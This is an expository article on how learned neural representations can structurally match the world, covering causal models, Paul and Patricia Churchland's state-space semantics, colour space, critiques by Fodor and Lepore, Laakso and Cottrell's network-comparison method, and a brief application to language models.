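# How Faithfully Learned Representations Match the Causal Structure of the World

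## What it means for an inner state to correspond to the world

A structural representation stands for a part of the world by sharing its pattern of relations, as a street map stands for a town. Philosophers and cognitive scientists use the idea to explain how a brain, or an artificial neural network (a program made of many simple connected units, whose connections change with training), could hold knowledge of its surroundings. On this view, learning produces inner states whose relations to one another match relations among things outside. The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland, who work closely with neuroscience, built an account of learning on such inner maps. Artiga (2026) lists ten works that defend some version of the view, and quotes the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini, who in 2018 saw "an emerging consensus" around it. This consensus is loose, since Facchin, in *Maps, simulations,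 spaces and dynamics*, finds at least four different notions that go by the same name.

### Vehicle, target and content

When a visitor uses a street map to find her way around a small town, the printed paper is the *vehicle*, the physical thing that does the representing. The town is the *target*, the part of the world she is using the map for on this occasion. The *content* is how the town would have to be for the map to be right. For example, Mill Street might have to run north from the church, and the river might have to have a single bridge.

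Each of these can change while the others stay the same. A photocopy is a new vehicle with the old content. If a flood carries off the bridge, the paper and its content are unchanged, but the map is now wrong about its target. If the visitor gets off the train one stop early and uses the map in the neighbouring town, her target is the town around her. The content does not fit that town, though it is still accurate for the one the map was drawn for.

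In a brain or a network, the vehicle is typically a pattern of activity. Egan (2014) describes a vehicle as a physical state or structure that has causal powers and produces behaviour, and distinguishes it from its content, which is what the state means. An experimenter can record a vehicle with an electrode or read it out of a computer's memory, but to assign it a content, she needs a further claim about how the pattern relates to the world.

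Cummins (1996), in *Representations, Targets, and Attitudes*, explains error as a mismatch between a representation's target, which is what the computation requires it to describe at that point, and its content, which is what it does describe. His example is a chess program computing ahead in an endgame. To choose its next move, the program must represent the board as it would stand after a certain series of moves. It constructs a grid of squares and pieces, but the grid describes a different position, which happens to be a stalemate, so the program rejects the move it was testing. The grid describes the stalemate flawlessly and is an error only because its target was the other position.

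Cummins holds that function determines which position is the target. If a program has a variable whose function is to hold the current position, then any grid stored in that variable has the current position as its target, whether the grid is right or wrong. Similarly, if the function of a simple visual system is to represent the layout of nearby objects, its target at each moment is the actual layout. Any claim about how well an inner state matches the world presupposes some account of what its target is, just as a map can be scored for fit only against a particular town.

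### Mappings that preserve structure

Suppose a bank stands 100 metres from a church and 350 metres from a school, and the church and the school are 300 metres apart. A map shows the bank, church and school as points *b*, *c* and *s*, at a scale of 1 centimetre to 100 metres. The bank is closer to the church than to the school, and *b* is closer to *c* than to *s*. In general, whenever one building is closer to a second than to a third, the same is true of their points. A pairing that preserves a relation in this way is called a *structure-preserving mapping*.

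The general case has two collections of items, each with relations among its members, and a rule *f* that assigns to each item *x* in the first collection an item *f(x)* in the second. The rule preserves a relation *R* if, whenever *R* holds among *x*, *y* and *z*, a corresponding relation *R\** holds among *f(x)*, *f(y)* and *f(z)*.

A rule can preserve some relations and lose others. Suppose the visitor sketches the three buildings from memory, with 2 centimetres between bank and church, 2.5 between church and school, and 4 between bank and school. Her sketch preserves all the "closer to" facts but distorts the proportions. The school is really three times as far from the church as the bank is, but in the sketch it is only a quarter farther. Whether the sketch matches the town therefore depends on which relations are supposed to match.

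The relations on the two sides also don't have to be of the same kind. Facchin gives the example of oceanographic maps, on which shades of colour stand for depths, so "darker than" on the map corresponds to "deeper than" in the sea. If the relations had to be of the same kind, the idea would be of little use for brains, because two parts of a brain can't be 300 metres apart, even if they represent places that are.

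Mathematicians call a mapping an *isomorphism* if it is one-to-one and preserves every relation under consideration in both directions. The mapping of the three buildings qualifies because each building has its own point, each point has its own building, and "closer to" holds among the points exactly when it holds among the buildings. A *homomorphism* is looser. It also carries relations across, but several items may share one image. Suppose a sea chart uses five blues, one for each thousand metres of depth, with darker blues for deeper water. If one spot is at least as deep as another, its blue is at least as dark. The converse does not hold, because two spots with the same blue, such as those at 2,100 and 2,900 metres, may differ in depth by hundreds of metres. The chart loses some differences in depth but never reverses their order. A street map also loses distinctions when it shows a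 row of houses as one grey block.

Such a mapping is useful because people can learn about a thing by reasoning directly about its representation. Swoyer (1991), in *Structural representation and surrogative reasoning*, made this kind of reasoning the defining feature of structural representation. It works because the representation shares a structure with what it depicts. A walker, for example, can find out which of two routes is shorter by measuring them on a map with a ruler.

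In a paper map, the relations that matter hold among the parts of a single vehicle. In a brain, they may instead hold among whole patterns of activity that occur at different times. Each pattern across a group of units is a point in a *state space*, which has one dimension for each unit's activity, so a group of three units has a three-dimensional space. The patterns that two similar faces produce might lie close together in that space, and the patterns for two very different faces far apart, as the points for the bank and the school do on paper.

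The relations may also be steps from one state to the next. To explain a notion that Cummins put forward in 1989, Facchin gives the example of a computer that tracks a shop's stock. One of its inner states stands for the stock and another for the goods just sold. The computer subtracts to reach a state that stands for the remaining stock, and this step mirrors the change in the storeroom.

### Causal structure

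Some of the relations that an inner structure might match are causal, such as a storeroom emptying because people buy things. Causal relations are now usually defined in terms of interventions. *Causal Inference* (Wang, Richardson and Robins, 2025) describes its field as the science of understanding what interventions lead to. An *intervention* sets a variable from outside, so that its usual causes no longer fix its value, and leaves the processes that govern the other variables alone. The *causal structure* of a set of variables consists of the facts about which interventions on some of them would change which others, and how.

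The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) introduces the subject with a girl, a stone and a window. Let the variable *S* be 1 if Suzy throws and 0 if she does not, and let *W* be 1 if the window breaks and 0 if it stays whole. A *causal graph* draws an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects, and for this case the graph is simply

*S* → *W*.

The arrow means that an intervention on the throw can make a difference to the window. If someone holds Suzy's arm, the glass stays whole. There is no arrow back, because interventions on the window make no difference to the throw. If a neighbour breaks the glass with a hammer, that sets *W* to 1 but doesn't change whether Suzy throws. During this intervention, the throw no longer determines whether the window breaks, so one can picture the hammer as cutting the arrow into *W*.

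Whether one variable affects another directly depends on the choice of variables. If we add a variable *H* for whether the stone hits the glass, the graph becomes *S* → *H* → *W*, with no arrow from *S* straight to *W*. A graph also doesn't show how one variable affects another. In another example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a gas grill's graph has an arrow from the flame to the meat, but it takes an equation to specify that a low flame gives rare meat and a high one gives well-done meat. The encyclopedia uses "causal structure" for the arrows alone. The wider definition above also includes the equations, so two systems can have the same arrows and still differ in causal structure.

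Two things can be correlated although neither causes the other. Low atmospheric pressure, for example, both makes a barometer fall and brings on storms, so low readings and storms tend to occur together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* uses this case to distinguish observing a reading from setting it. *P(storm | reading = low)* is the probability of a storm given that someone *observes* a low reading, and *P(storm | do(reading = low))* is the probability given that someone *sets* the needle to low, for instance on the toss of a coin. Observing a low reading raises the probability of a storm above its ordinary level, but setting the needle leaves it unchanged because the needle's position no longer depends on the pressure. A person who knew only how often readings and storms coincide could forecast the weather quite well, and might still wrongly believe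 that smashing the barometer would prevent a storm.

Only some ways of changing a variable count as interventions. Suppose a doctor gives patients a pill, and being treated raises their hopes and speeds their recovery. Patients who took the pill do better, yet the drug in it may do nothing. To exclude such cases, the philosopher James Woodward sets four conditions for an intervention on *X* that tests for an effect on *Y*, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports. The intervention alone must determine the value of *X*. It must not directly cause *Y* by a route that bypasses *X*, as the patients' hopes bypass the drug. It must not be caused by anything that influences *Y* by such a route. And it must leave unchanged any causes of *Y* that are not on the path from the intervention through *X* to *Y*. These conditions don't require a human to intervene. The moon's pull causes the tides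 even though no one can move the moon, because the definition concerns only what would happen to the tides if something did.

### Sentences, maps and the questions about fit

Another familiar way for something to correspond to the world is the way a true sentence does. "The bank is closer to the church than to the school" is either true or false, whereas a map of the town seems to be better or worse by degrees. A map that shows one street as a little too long is slightly worse, but still good for most purposes. One error in a map can also affect many of the relations it shows. Misplacing one point on a map of twenty can make its distances to all nineteen others wrong, but one false sentence in a list of independent sentences doesn't affect the truth of the others.

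Camp (2018), in *Why Maps are Not Propositional*, accepts that truth, which is all-or-nothing, and accuracy, which comes in degrees, point to two kinds of representation, discrete for sentences and more holistic for maps. But she also notes that people do call maps true or false, usually for a particular purpose and often considering only part of the map. She adds that judging a book for accuracy is at least as natural as judging it for truth, even though a book is made of sentences.

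If a learning system acquires something more like a map than a list of sentences, we can ask about its *fidelity*, the degree to which the structure among its inner states matches the structure of the target. One question is whether fidelity really comes in degrees, so that one system's inner structure could match the world better than another's, or whether a match simply holds or fails. Another is whether the inner states capture causal relations or only correlations. A brain or network trained on a thousand days of weather might have inner states whose relations reflect only which things occur together, or states whose relations reflect what would change if someone moved a barometer's needle. Both could give the same forecasts on every ordinary day. A third question is how an investigator who has recorded the inner states should measure fidelity, which requires deciding which states to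 pair with which variables in the world and finding a way to quantify the fit.

Facchin distinguishes two questions about representation. The status question is what makes a state a representation rather than just another link in a chain of causes. The content question is why a representation stands for one target and not another. How well a representation fits its target is a further question, since a poor map is still a map, and two things can match closely in structure without either representing the other, as two copies of the same street map do.

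Fidelity is a relation between a structure and its target, so whether a representation is faithful is a separate question from whether the system consciously experiences what it represents. A surveyor can judge the accuracy of a paper map by checking it against the streets, without supposing that the map is aware of anything.

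## The Churchlands' account of learned maps

Paul and Patricia Churchland hold that a brain comes to know its surroundings by forming maps of them in its patterns of activity. They developed the idea together over several decades. Patricia has concentrated on neurobiology and Paul on artificial networks, according to Matthew Brown, a philosopher whose dissertation Paul supervised (*Why We Should Be Reading Paul Churchland Right Now*, Blog of the APA, 2026). The account is easiest to follow in an artificial network, where an investigator can measure every quantity.

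### How training produces a map

The simplest networks of this kind have three layers of units. If the input is a photograph of a face, each input unit might take the brightness of one dot. The input units send signals to a middle layer, which sends signals on to the output units. Every connection has a *weight*, a number that multiplies the signal passing along it. Each unit adds up the weighted signals it receives. Its activity stays low until the total nears a threshold, then climbs steeply.

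The middle units define a state space. Suppose there are only three. One photograph of Anna might produce the activities (0.9, 0.2, 0.4) and another (0.8, 0.3, 0.4), which are two points about 0.14 apart. If a photograph of Boris produces (0.2, 0.7, 0.9), that point is about 1.0 away from Anna's first point. Before training, the weights are random, and the layout of the points reflects little more than how similar the images are pixel by pixel.

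One of Paul's favourite examples is a face network that Garrison Cottrell described in 1991. Training adjusted the network's weights until it could reproduce an input image of a face at its output (Isaac 2014, *Review of Paul M. Churchland, Plato's Camera*). When the middle layer of such a network has fewer units than the image has dots, it can't carry each dot separately, so training can reduce the errors only by exploiting regularities among faces, such as features that tend to vary together. Although Cottrell's network never had to sort the faces into kinds, after training male and female faces occupied separate regions of the middle layer's state space, and photographs of the same person lay close together.

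Brown describes a similar network that learns to classify faces as male or female. On the network's map, typical faces of each sex lie near the centre of that sex's region, exaggerated ones lie at the extremes, and ambiguous ones lie along the border. He expects such a map to be fairly accurate, provided that the training faces are representative of those the network will later classify and that the difference between male and female is a real dimension of similarity among them. If all the men in the training photographs wore hats, the regions might separate hats from bare heads.

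When the photograph is removed, the activity it caused dies out, but the weights stay the same. They determine which point any future photograph will produce, so they fix the layout of the whole space. This layout is Paul's lasting map. The current activity marks a place on it, which Paul calls *indexing* the map. A blurred or half-covered photograph may still produce a point near the right region, and the network then outputs the complete face. Paul treats this *vector completion* as a basic form of inference because the output goes beyond what the input supplied.

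Patricia Churchland and Sejnowski's *Neural Representation and Neural Computation* (1990) examines a larger network, NETtalk, which Sejnowski, a neuroscientist, had built with C. R. Rosenberg. NETtalk learned to turn written English into speech sounds. It took in seven letters at a time through 203 input units, had 80 units in the middle layer, and produced the sound of the middle letter on 26 output units. After each attempt, back-propagation compared the output with the correct sound and changed each of the 18,629 weights slightly to reduce the error. If we treat each weight as a dimension of a second space, training follows a path through that space to a point where the average error is low. Each point on the path determines a different layout for the 80-dimensional space of middle-layer activity.

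To find the final layout, the researchers averaged the activity for each of 79 pairings of a letter with a sound, such as *c* with the hard sound in "cat", and then grouped the averages by closeness. All the vowels formed one group, separate from the consonants, and within it the pairings for *a* were grouped together, as were those for *e*, and so on. Nobody had programmed this arrangement. When training started from different random weights, individual units ended up responding very differently, but the grouping of vowels reappeared in every network that the researchers analysed. The arrangement of consonants varied more. These results show that much of a map can survive large changes in what the individual units do. They don't show that every successful learner would arrive at the same map, because these networks shared a design, a learning rule and a set of words.

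Churchland and Sejnowski present NETtalk as a demonstration of what networks can do, not as a model of how people read. They also accept that brains can't use back-propagation literally, because error signals would have to travel backwards along the same fibres that carried the original signals. Paul Churchland begins *Plato's Camera* (2012) with error correction of this kind. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he later replaces it with *Hebbian learning*, in which a connection grows stronger when the neurons it joins are active together.

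### What a whole map portrays

In the chapter "Neurosemantics" of *Neurophilosophy at Work* (2007), Paul Churchland contrasts his *state-space semantics* with the language-of-thought theory, which the philosopher Jerry Fodor championed. On Fodor's theory, thinking uses word-like inner symbols that combine as words do in sentences. For Paul, a concept is a point, region or trajectory in a state space. A trajectory is a path through successive points, so it can represent a process that unfolds over time.

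Paul denies that reference, the tie between a single term and the thing it names, is as central as philosophers usually think. A region of the face space gets its content from its position relative to the other regions, much as an unlabelled dot on a street map can stand for the church because of its distances from the dots around it. The whole map portrays a whole domain. Paul called this view *domain-portrayal semantics* in a 2007 paper on colour, where he described homomorphisms between inner maps and outer domains as "the essence of the brain's representational achievements". *Prospects for Naturalizing Color* (Isaac 2009) quotes the paper at length.

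An inner state can match the world in this way without looking like the thing it stands for. Isaac's review distinguishes first-order resemblance, in which a representation shares properties with its object, from second-order resemblance, in which the two share only a structure. A brain state that represented red by being red would have the first kind. Paul believes that demanding first-order resemblance leads philosophers towards idealism, the doctrine that reality itself is mental. The reasoning might be that nothing in a hot stove resembles the feeling of heat, so if representing requires resembling, the feeling represents nothing outside the mind. Churchland and Sejnowski also avoid this conclusion, because they allow that inner experiences "may represent but not resemble the outer reality".

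The main rivals to Paul's account of content are *indicator theories*, which say that a state means whatever reliably causes it. Fodor and the philosopher Fred Dretske both defended versions of this view. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Paul objects that no law of nature links socks to any particular brain state. He also holds that nothing can represent without some comprehension. A doorbell responds reliably when someone presses the button, but it has no map in which that response has a place.

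Another network in Churchland and Sejnowski's paper shows how investigators can mistake what a unit represents if they consider only what makes it respond. Sidney Lehky and Sejnowski trained the network to compute the curvature of surfaces from shaded images. Its middle units responded best to bars and edges of light, like certain cells in the visual cortex that scientists had widely assumed to detect the boundaries of objects. But the network's units helped to compute curvature. To find that function, an investigator would also have had to trace where the units' signals went and what they did there.

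This counts against the simplest indicator theories, but it doesn't establish Paul's alternative. As Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews points out, many philosophers already explain a state's meaning by both its causes and how the rest of the system uses it, and they could adopt state spaces as an account of the vehicles of representation. Fodor doesn't need a strict law about socks either, only a reliable causal connection that meets a further condition. If cows on dark nights sometimes trigger the state that horses trigger, the state still means *horse*, as long as cows trigger it only because horses do.

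Structure alone may also fail to determine which domain a map portrays. Isaac notes in his review that some hexagons represent France and others don't, although France's outline resembles them all equally. In his 2009 paper, he suggests specifying the mapping between an inner space and a domain and also explaining the causal processes that produced it. Causes could then help determine which domain the map portrays, while its structure supplied the content. This softens Paul's opposition to causal theories but keeps his idea that a map's content comes from its structure.

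### Three levels of learning

*Plato's Camera* distinguishes three levels of learning. The first is the slow adjustment of connections, which humans share with other animals. Isaac explains that the book's title refers to this level, at which the brain records the abstract categories of the world as a camera records a scene. Paul calls what the brain records the "timeless and invariant background structure" of the physical universe.

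At the second level, a person applies an existing map to a new domain. Newton did this when he saw that the force that pulls an apple to the ground might also explain the moon's orbit. Paul thinks such leaps depend on feedback connections in the brain, because they let its current state affect how it interprets incoming signals. The third level is unique to humans and works through language and institutions. People keep records, argue, and teach one another, so a society can preserve and correct what its members have learned.

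Paul counts a scientific theory as a map too, typically one so complicated that the scientist using it could not put all of it into sentences. He uses this idea to answer the *pessimistic meta-induction*, the argument that because many successful theories of the past turned out to be false, today's successful theories are probably false too. Paul replies that the old theories were partly correct maps, and that scientists replaced them with maps that explained and predicted more. From this record he concludes, by an optimistic induction, that future theories will be more accurate still.

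His reply makes sense only if correspondence comes in degrees. If every theory were simply true or false, replacing one false theory with another would bring science no closer to the truth. He also has to assume that the maps that predicted more fitted the world better.

### Brains that predict

Patricia Churchland's *How do neurons know?* (2004) begins with the advantage that moving animals gain from predicting where food and danger are. Their brains therefore map the parts of the world that matter to them. A human may represent a pond as a source of drinking water or irrigation, while a dog may represent it as a place to swim and a frog as a place to lay eggs and catch flies. She adds that brains map their worlds with varying degrees of complexity, citing "Neural Worlds and Real Worlds", her 2002 paper with Paul Churchland.

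She describes Leslie Real's experiment with bees. Every blue plastic flower in an enclosure held two millilitres of sugar solution. A third of the yellow ones held six millilitres and the rest held none, so both colours averaged two. After some sampling, the bees went to the blue flowers 85 per cent of the time, which suggests a mild preference for the reliable source. When the yellow flowers held more on average, the bees changed their pattern.

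A model by Read Montague and Peter Dayan explains how a simple circuit could do this. In it, a neuron called VUMmx1 signals the difference between the reward a bee expected and the reward it got. If the bee expects two millilitres and finds six, the difference is plus four, and connections from the neurons that responded to the flower grow stronger. If it finds none, they grow weaker. The connections come to reflect how much sugar goes with each colour. But the colour doesn't cause the sugar, so changing a flower's colour would not change how much sugar it holds.

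Patricia thinks more intelligent animals go further and improve their grasp of what depends on what. Someone who fishes for trout learns that cool water and shady pools raise the chance of a catch and that a lucky hat makes no difference. She writes that accidental correlations, such as breaking a tooth on Friday the thirteenth, do not predict well in the long run, while causal ones, such as breaking a tooth while chewing hard candy, do. This leaves out correlations that predict reliably without being causal, such as the one between low barometer readings and storms. Still, her aim is explicitly causal, since she writes that brains keep trying to devise hypotheses that "more accurately map the causal structure of reality".

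Recent neuroscience gives the idea of brain maps some support, though different findings support different versions of it. Patricia Churchland (2026) reports in *Introduction to Issue of Principia on Neurophilosophy* that Martin Sereno and colleagues found orderly layouts even in areas such as the prefrontal cortex, where neuroscientists had long assumed there were none. These maps are laid out in brain tissue, and position in the tissue is one of the relations that match what is mapped. Paul Churchland's maps lie in the space of possible activity patterns, where two neighbouring points may involve neurons far apart in the brain. To find one of his maps, a researcher has to record many neurons together and compare whole patterns.

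Patricia Churchland explains that single neurons in the motor cortex do not respond to particular movements or even to particular patterns of muscle activity. Mark Churchland and Krishna Shenoy looked at the whole population of neurons and found an orderly relation between its activity while an animal prepares to reach and its activity during the reach. This shows that a state space can explain what single neurons can't. It is weaker evidence for inner maps of the outside world, because these patterns help to produce a movement and may not represent anything. Patricia herself repeats the complaint that neuroscience has a lot of data but little theory.

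### Is colour experience a map?

Colour is a good test because scientists know a great deal about both experienced colours and the surface properties they are proposed to match. Experienced colours form a three-dimensional space, roughly the shape of a spindle, in which hue runs around the axis, saturation increases outwards and brightness increases upwards. A surface's *reflectance profile* gives the percentage of light that it reflects at each wavelength. In his 2007 paper on colour, Paul claimed that the space of experienced colours is a map of the space of these profiles.

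Many different profiles look the same. If Paul grouped together all the profiles that look red to people, the match with experience would be trivial, so he needs a way to group them that doesn't mention an observer.

Isaac's 2009 paper sets out Paul's solution. Draw the profile for visible light, from about 400 to 700 nanometres, on a sheet of paper, and roll the sheet into a cylinder so that its two ends meet. A flat cut through the cylinder at an angle makes an ellipse. Now choose the ellipse that has the same area beneath it as the profile and that otherwise follows the profile as closely as possible. If the sheet is unrolled again, the ellipse becomes a single wave:

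*r*(λ) = *a* + *b* cos(θ(λ) − φ), with θ(λ) = 360° × (λ − 400)/300.

Here λ is the wavelength in nanometres, θ(λ) is its position around the cylinder, and *r*(λ) is the wave's percentage reflectance at that wavelength. The height *a* equals the profile's average reflectance, *b* grows with the tilt of the cut, and φ is the position of the crest. Paul pairs height with brightness, tilt with saturation, and crest position with hue. A surface whose wave has a crest of 80 per cent at 650 nanometres and a trough of 20 per cent at 500 would have *a* = 50 and *b* = 30, and should look strongly reddish. A grey surface reflects all wavelengths about equally, so its *b* is close to zero.

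Many jagged profiles share the same best-fitting wave, so the mapping from profiles to colours is a homomorphism, like the sea chart's. Rolling up the sheet brings the shortest visible wavelengths next to the longest, just as purples join violet to red in the circle of hues. The match is not exact, and Paul discusses how one space stretches distances relative to the other. Part of the match is guaranteed, because any method of summarising profiles by three numbers would produce a three-dimensional space.

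Isaac objects that the colour a person sees depends on what surrounds it. Experiments show that two physically different lights that look the same in one setting still match when the setting changes for both. But the colour they both appear to have may change. Similarly, in several well-known illusions, two surface patches with identical profiles look different in colour because of the surfaces around them. One profile can therefore correspond to several places in colour space.

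Paul might count only the colours people see when a surface fills much of their view, but that depends on where the observer stands, so the definition would still depend on the observer. Isaac also imagines a cloth finely woven from blue and yellow threads. It looks striped blue and yellow from very close and green from farther away, so no single colour is the right one. He points out that dependence on context usually helps vision. An apple looks the same colour at noon and at twilight because vision relies more on the contrast between neighbouring surfaces than on the absolute amount of light.

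A defender of Paul can answer part of this by distinguishing the map from the position marked on it. In an illusion, the layout of colour space may still match that of the profiles while the surroundings shift the marked position to the wrong place, just as a walker with a good map can be mistaken about where she is. A single thread and a square metre of cloth are also different surfaces with different average profiles, so "blue", "yellow" and "green" could each be correct for one of them.

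But this defence requires some way to identify the right place that doesn't rely on how things look. Isaac notes that the moon seems larger near the horizon, which is clearly an illusion because we can measure its size independently of how it appears. For colour, he argues, the only test of the supposedly objective grouping is whether it agrees with experience. Anyone can compute Paul's ellipses without a viewer, but the reason to prefer them to another summary of the profiles is that they fit what viewers report.

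The neural evidence for the match was also incomplete in 2009. Paul had used a model network to link colour experience to three types of cell, which code red against green, blue against yellow, and white against black. Isaac quotes the vision scientist Brian Wandell, who found only a loose connection between this scheme and cells in the visual pathway, and no substantial population carrying the white–black signal. Paul's evidence therefore concerned the structure of colour experience more than the measured state space of any group of neurons.

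### Knowledge that doesn't fit on one map

A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews accepts that state spaces are a plausible basis for perception but argues that they omit much of what animals know. Suppose someone remembers three red tomatoes smashing on her kitchen floor. Her memory seems to link regions in separate spaces for colours, vegetables, numbers and places. Or suppose she meets a colleague on a walk and learns which house is the colleague's. This fact is not part of the enduring structure of the world, as the general layout of faces might be, but it lasts far longer than the activity of the moment. The review concludes that such memories are built from parts, much as sentences are, and that they bring back the idea of a language of thought.

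Learning can also be too fast for Paul's first level. A bee can learn the direction and distance of nectar by seeing another bee's dance once. A baboon can learn from a single overheard quarrel that two families have changed rank. Some structure also seems to come before any learning from experience. Yoichi Sugita raised monkeys that never saw a face, because the people around them wore masks, and later found that the monkeys could tell faces apart almost normally.

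The fast cases are the easiest for a Churchlandian to handle. If a bee already has a space of directions and distances, a dance only has to mark one point in it. The space itself was built slowly, earlier in the bee's life or in the evolution of its species. But the mark has to outlast the dance, and passing activity can't explain that. In her 2004 essay, Patricia describes changes in neurons that range from a depletion of chemical stores lasting two or three seconds to the growth of new branches, so the brain can store information in ways other than slow training. She also rejects any strict division between what genes and experience supply. Sugita's monkeys are therefore less of a problem for her than for Paul, who, according to the review, firmly opposes any significant role for innate structure.

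The memory of the kitchen is harder for Paul's account to explain, because a person who remembers three red tomatoes can also think of three green ones, or of red tomatoes in a shop. One could treat the memory as a single point in a larger space that combines the activities of several groups of neurons. That space would need a structure that lets her reuse the parts in this way, and it would then have the feature that defenders of a language of thought consider essential. A Churchlandian could accept this and hold that brains combine places on maps into sentence-like structures. That would limit the scope of Paul's account without showing that the maps fit badly.

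### Is success evidence of a good map?

Patricia says we can know that our hypotheses are becoming more adequate "only by their relative success in predicting and explaining." This could mean that success is our evidence for a match with the world, or that success is all there is to a good match.

Isaac thinks that the Churchlands' theory fits the second reading, a form of pragmatism, at least as well as the realism that Paul professes. He observes that Paul refuses to draw a sharp line between factual knowledge and practical skill, and judges theories by their consistency and overall success. Churchland and Sejnowski hesitate on the same point in 1990. They argue that evolution requires only that an animal's inner models be good enough for survival, and they leave the pursuit of truth, "or perhaps empirical adequacy" (fitting what people can observe), to science.

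The choice of reading matters for Paul's optimistic induction. If "more accurate" only meant "more successful", as on the second reading, he would just be predicting that successful theories will give way to more successful ones, and he could no longer explain their success by their accuracy. The first reading fits most of what the Churchlands write. Patricia's sentence is about how we know, and she insists in the same passage that reality is not an idea created by minds. Paul defines the match as a homomorphism, which can hold whether or not anyone uses it to make predictions.

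On this reading, success is good evidence only for the relations that produced it. A frog's success at catching flies shows that some of its inner states fit the flies' movements, but not that it has an accurate map of where the pond's water comes from. Success across many different tasks is better evidence, because an error in the map is then more likely to cause a failure. Patricia's test also includes explanation, which seems to require more than prediction. But if explaining a storm means identifying its causes, we already need to know something about causal structure to tell whether an explanation succeeds.

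Elsewhere in *Neurophilosophy at Work*, Paul discusses Turing's test, in which a machine has to converse well enough to pass for a person. He argues that any such conversation contains a finite number of questions and answers, so it can never prove which general rule the machine follows. To judge better, he says, investigators should examine the machine's internal procedures. The same reasoning applies to maps, since two systems could make the same correct predictions on every trial and still have differently organised state spaces.

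### Language models

Brown argues on the Blog of the APA that Paul's account applies, with only minor changes, to large language models, the networks behind systems such as ChatGPT. Their designs differ considerably from those Paul wrote about, but they still consist of layers of units joined by weights, and their activity still defines high-dimensional spaces. Many critics deny that language models reason or have any model of the world. Brown replies that if Paul is right, reasoning is just transforming patterns in such a space, and the space itself is the model of the world. He offers this as a starting point and allows that it may not survive closer scrutiny.

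His argument shows what Paul's theory would imply about these systems, but not how well any of their inner spaces fit the world. A language model trains on human writing, so it most directly maps the structure of that writing. Brown expects its maps to capture something of the world too, because people write down what they know, but he calls this knowledge second-hand. In *Plato's Camera*, people and other animals first form maps through their senses, and language comes later as a way to share and correct the results. A model trained only on text starts from the record left by this third-level learning. If the record is wrong about something, a model can match it closely and be wrong about the world in the same way.

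## Comparing inner spaces by their distances

Judging how well an inner map fits something requires comparing their structures. In 1992, the philosophers Jerry Fodor and Ernie Lepore argued that Paul Churchland's theory gave no way to compare even two people's maps. Churchland eventually answered that maps could be compared by the distances between points within each map. Neuroscientists and AI researchers now use this method to compare brains and networks.

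### Fodor and Lepore's challenge

Fodor and Lepore (1999), in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, restate their objection using a space of faces, in which one dimension might be the width of the nose. The argument has five steps:

1. On Churchland's theory, the content of a state is its position in a state space. Two people have similar concepts if the concepts occupy similar positions.
2. A position consists of a value on each dimension, so we can compare positions in two spaces only if the spaces have the same dimensions.
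3. The dimensions must also stand for the same properties. If we replaced the width of a face's nose with the weight of its owner, closeness in the space would no longer predict which faces look alike.
4. People's concepts rarely share all their dimensions. Suppose one person believes that Nebraska is about a thousand miles from Guadalajara, and another has never heard of Guadalajara. The first person's concept of Nebraska has a value on a dimension that the second person's space lacks.
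5. A theory of similar content therefore has to explain what each dimension stands for. The explanation can't be that the dimension has a position in some further space, because we would then have to interpret the dimensions of that space too.

In the 1992 version, Fodor and Lepore concluded that this was "surely just the old semantic identity problem back again". Churchland had hoped to replace older theories of meaning, but he seemed to need one to interpret his dimensions.

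He could stop the regress by appealing to causes. Perhaps a dimension stands for redness because red things cause activity along it. Fodor and Lepore don't object to this, but they ask why the same account wouldn't work for every concept. A state could then mean *dog* because dogs cause it, and its position in the space would contribute nothing to its meaning.

### Churchland's answer

In 1998, Churchland replied that a point's content depends on its causal links to the world and on its position relative to other points, not on its position relative to the axes. Redrawing the grid on a town map at a different angle changes every building's coordinates but not the distances between buildings. An investigator can therefore compare two brains by checking whether items that lie close together in one also lie close together in the other. She can do this without knowing what any dimension stands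 for, even if the brains have different numbers of neurons.

Churchland took the method from Aarre Laakso, a philosopher, and Garrison Cottrell, whose face network he had long used as an example. Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, present the same items to two networks and label each point in the middle layer with the item that produced it. Within each network, they compute the straight-line distance between every two points:

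*d(x, y)* = √[(*x*₁ − *y*₁)² + (*x*₂ − *y*₂)² + …],

where *x*₁ and *y*₁ are the first unit's activities for the two items, *x*₂ and *y*₂ are the second unit's, and so on. With *m* items, each network has *m*(*m* − 1)/2 distances. The researchers then correlate the two lists. The correlation is 1 if the distances in one network rise in perfect step with those in the other, and about 0 if they are unrelated. Shifting, turning or mirroring a whole pattern of points leaves its distances unchanged, and enlarging the pattern leaves the correlation unchanged.

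Laakso and Cottrell tried this on networks that learned to sort 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. The data came from a spectrophotometer, which measures light at each wavelength. The researchers coded the samples in four ways, which they compared to the sensory systems of four species:

- The *real* code used twelve of the readings for each sample, each as a number between 0 and 1.
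- The *binary* code turned each of the twelve readings into eight zeros and ones, which made 96 inputs.
- The *gaussian* code turned each reading into a bump of activity spread over five units.
- The *sequential* code gave only the sample's place in the list, from 001 to 627, with one unit for each digit. Since the list went through the colours in order, this number still carried some information about colour.

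Five networks were trained on each code, each with three middle units and different random starting weights. Correlations between networks with the same code were all above 0.87. Correlations between networks with different codes were above 0.8 for the real, binary and gaussian codes, and somewhat lower when one network used the sequential code.

The agreement across codes is less impressive because the distances among the raw inputs already agreed. Input distances for the real and gaussian codes had a correlation of nearly 1, and those for the binary code had a correlation of about 0.6 with each of them. The sequential code is a harder test because its input distances were almost unrelated to those of the other codes.

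In a second experiment, Laakso and Cottrell varied the size of the middle layer from one to ten units and used all 61 readings for the real code. Networks with one or two middle units failed to learn. For each code, the correlation between networks with three to ten units averaged 0.93. Between networks with the real code and networks with the sequential code, the average was only about 0.3, which they attribute mainly to shorter training. In these experiments, the number of units had little effect on the correlation, but using very different input codes could lower it substantially.

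Some of the agreement also follows from the task. Every network had to produce the same five labels, which is easy to do by placing samples of the same colour close together and samples of different colours far apart. The distances in two such networks would be correlated even if one placed blue next to green and the other placed blue next to red. A longer article from 2000 reports similar results with a measure that uses only the rank order of the distances.

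### Neural spaces and semantic spaces

Fodor and Lepore reply that Churchland has confused neural space, where each dimension is the activity of one neuron, with semantic space, where each dimension is a property such as hardness. Laakso and Cottrell show how to compare networks with different numbers of units, but Fodor and Lepore had asked how people with different beliefs could have similar concepts.

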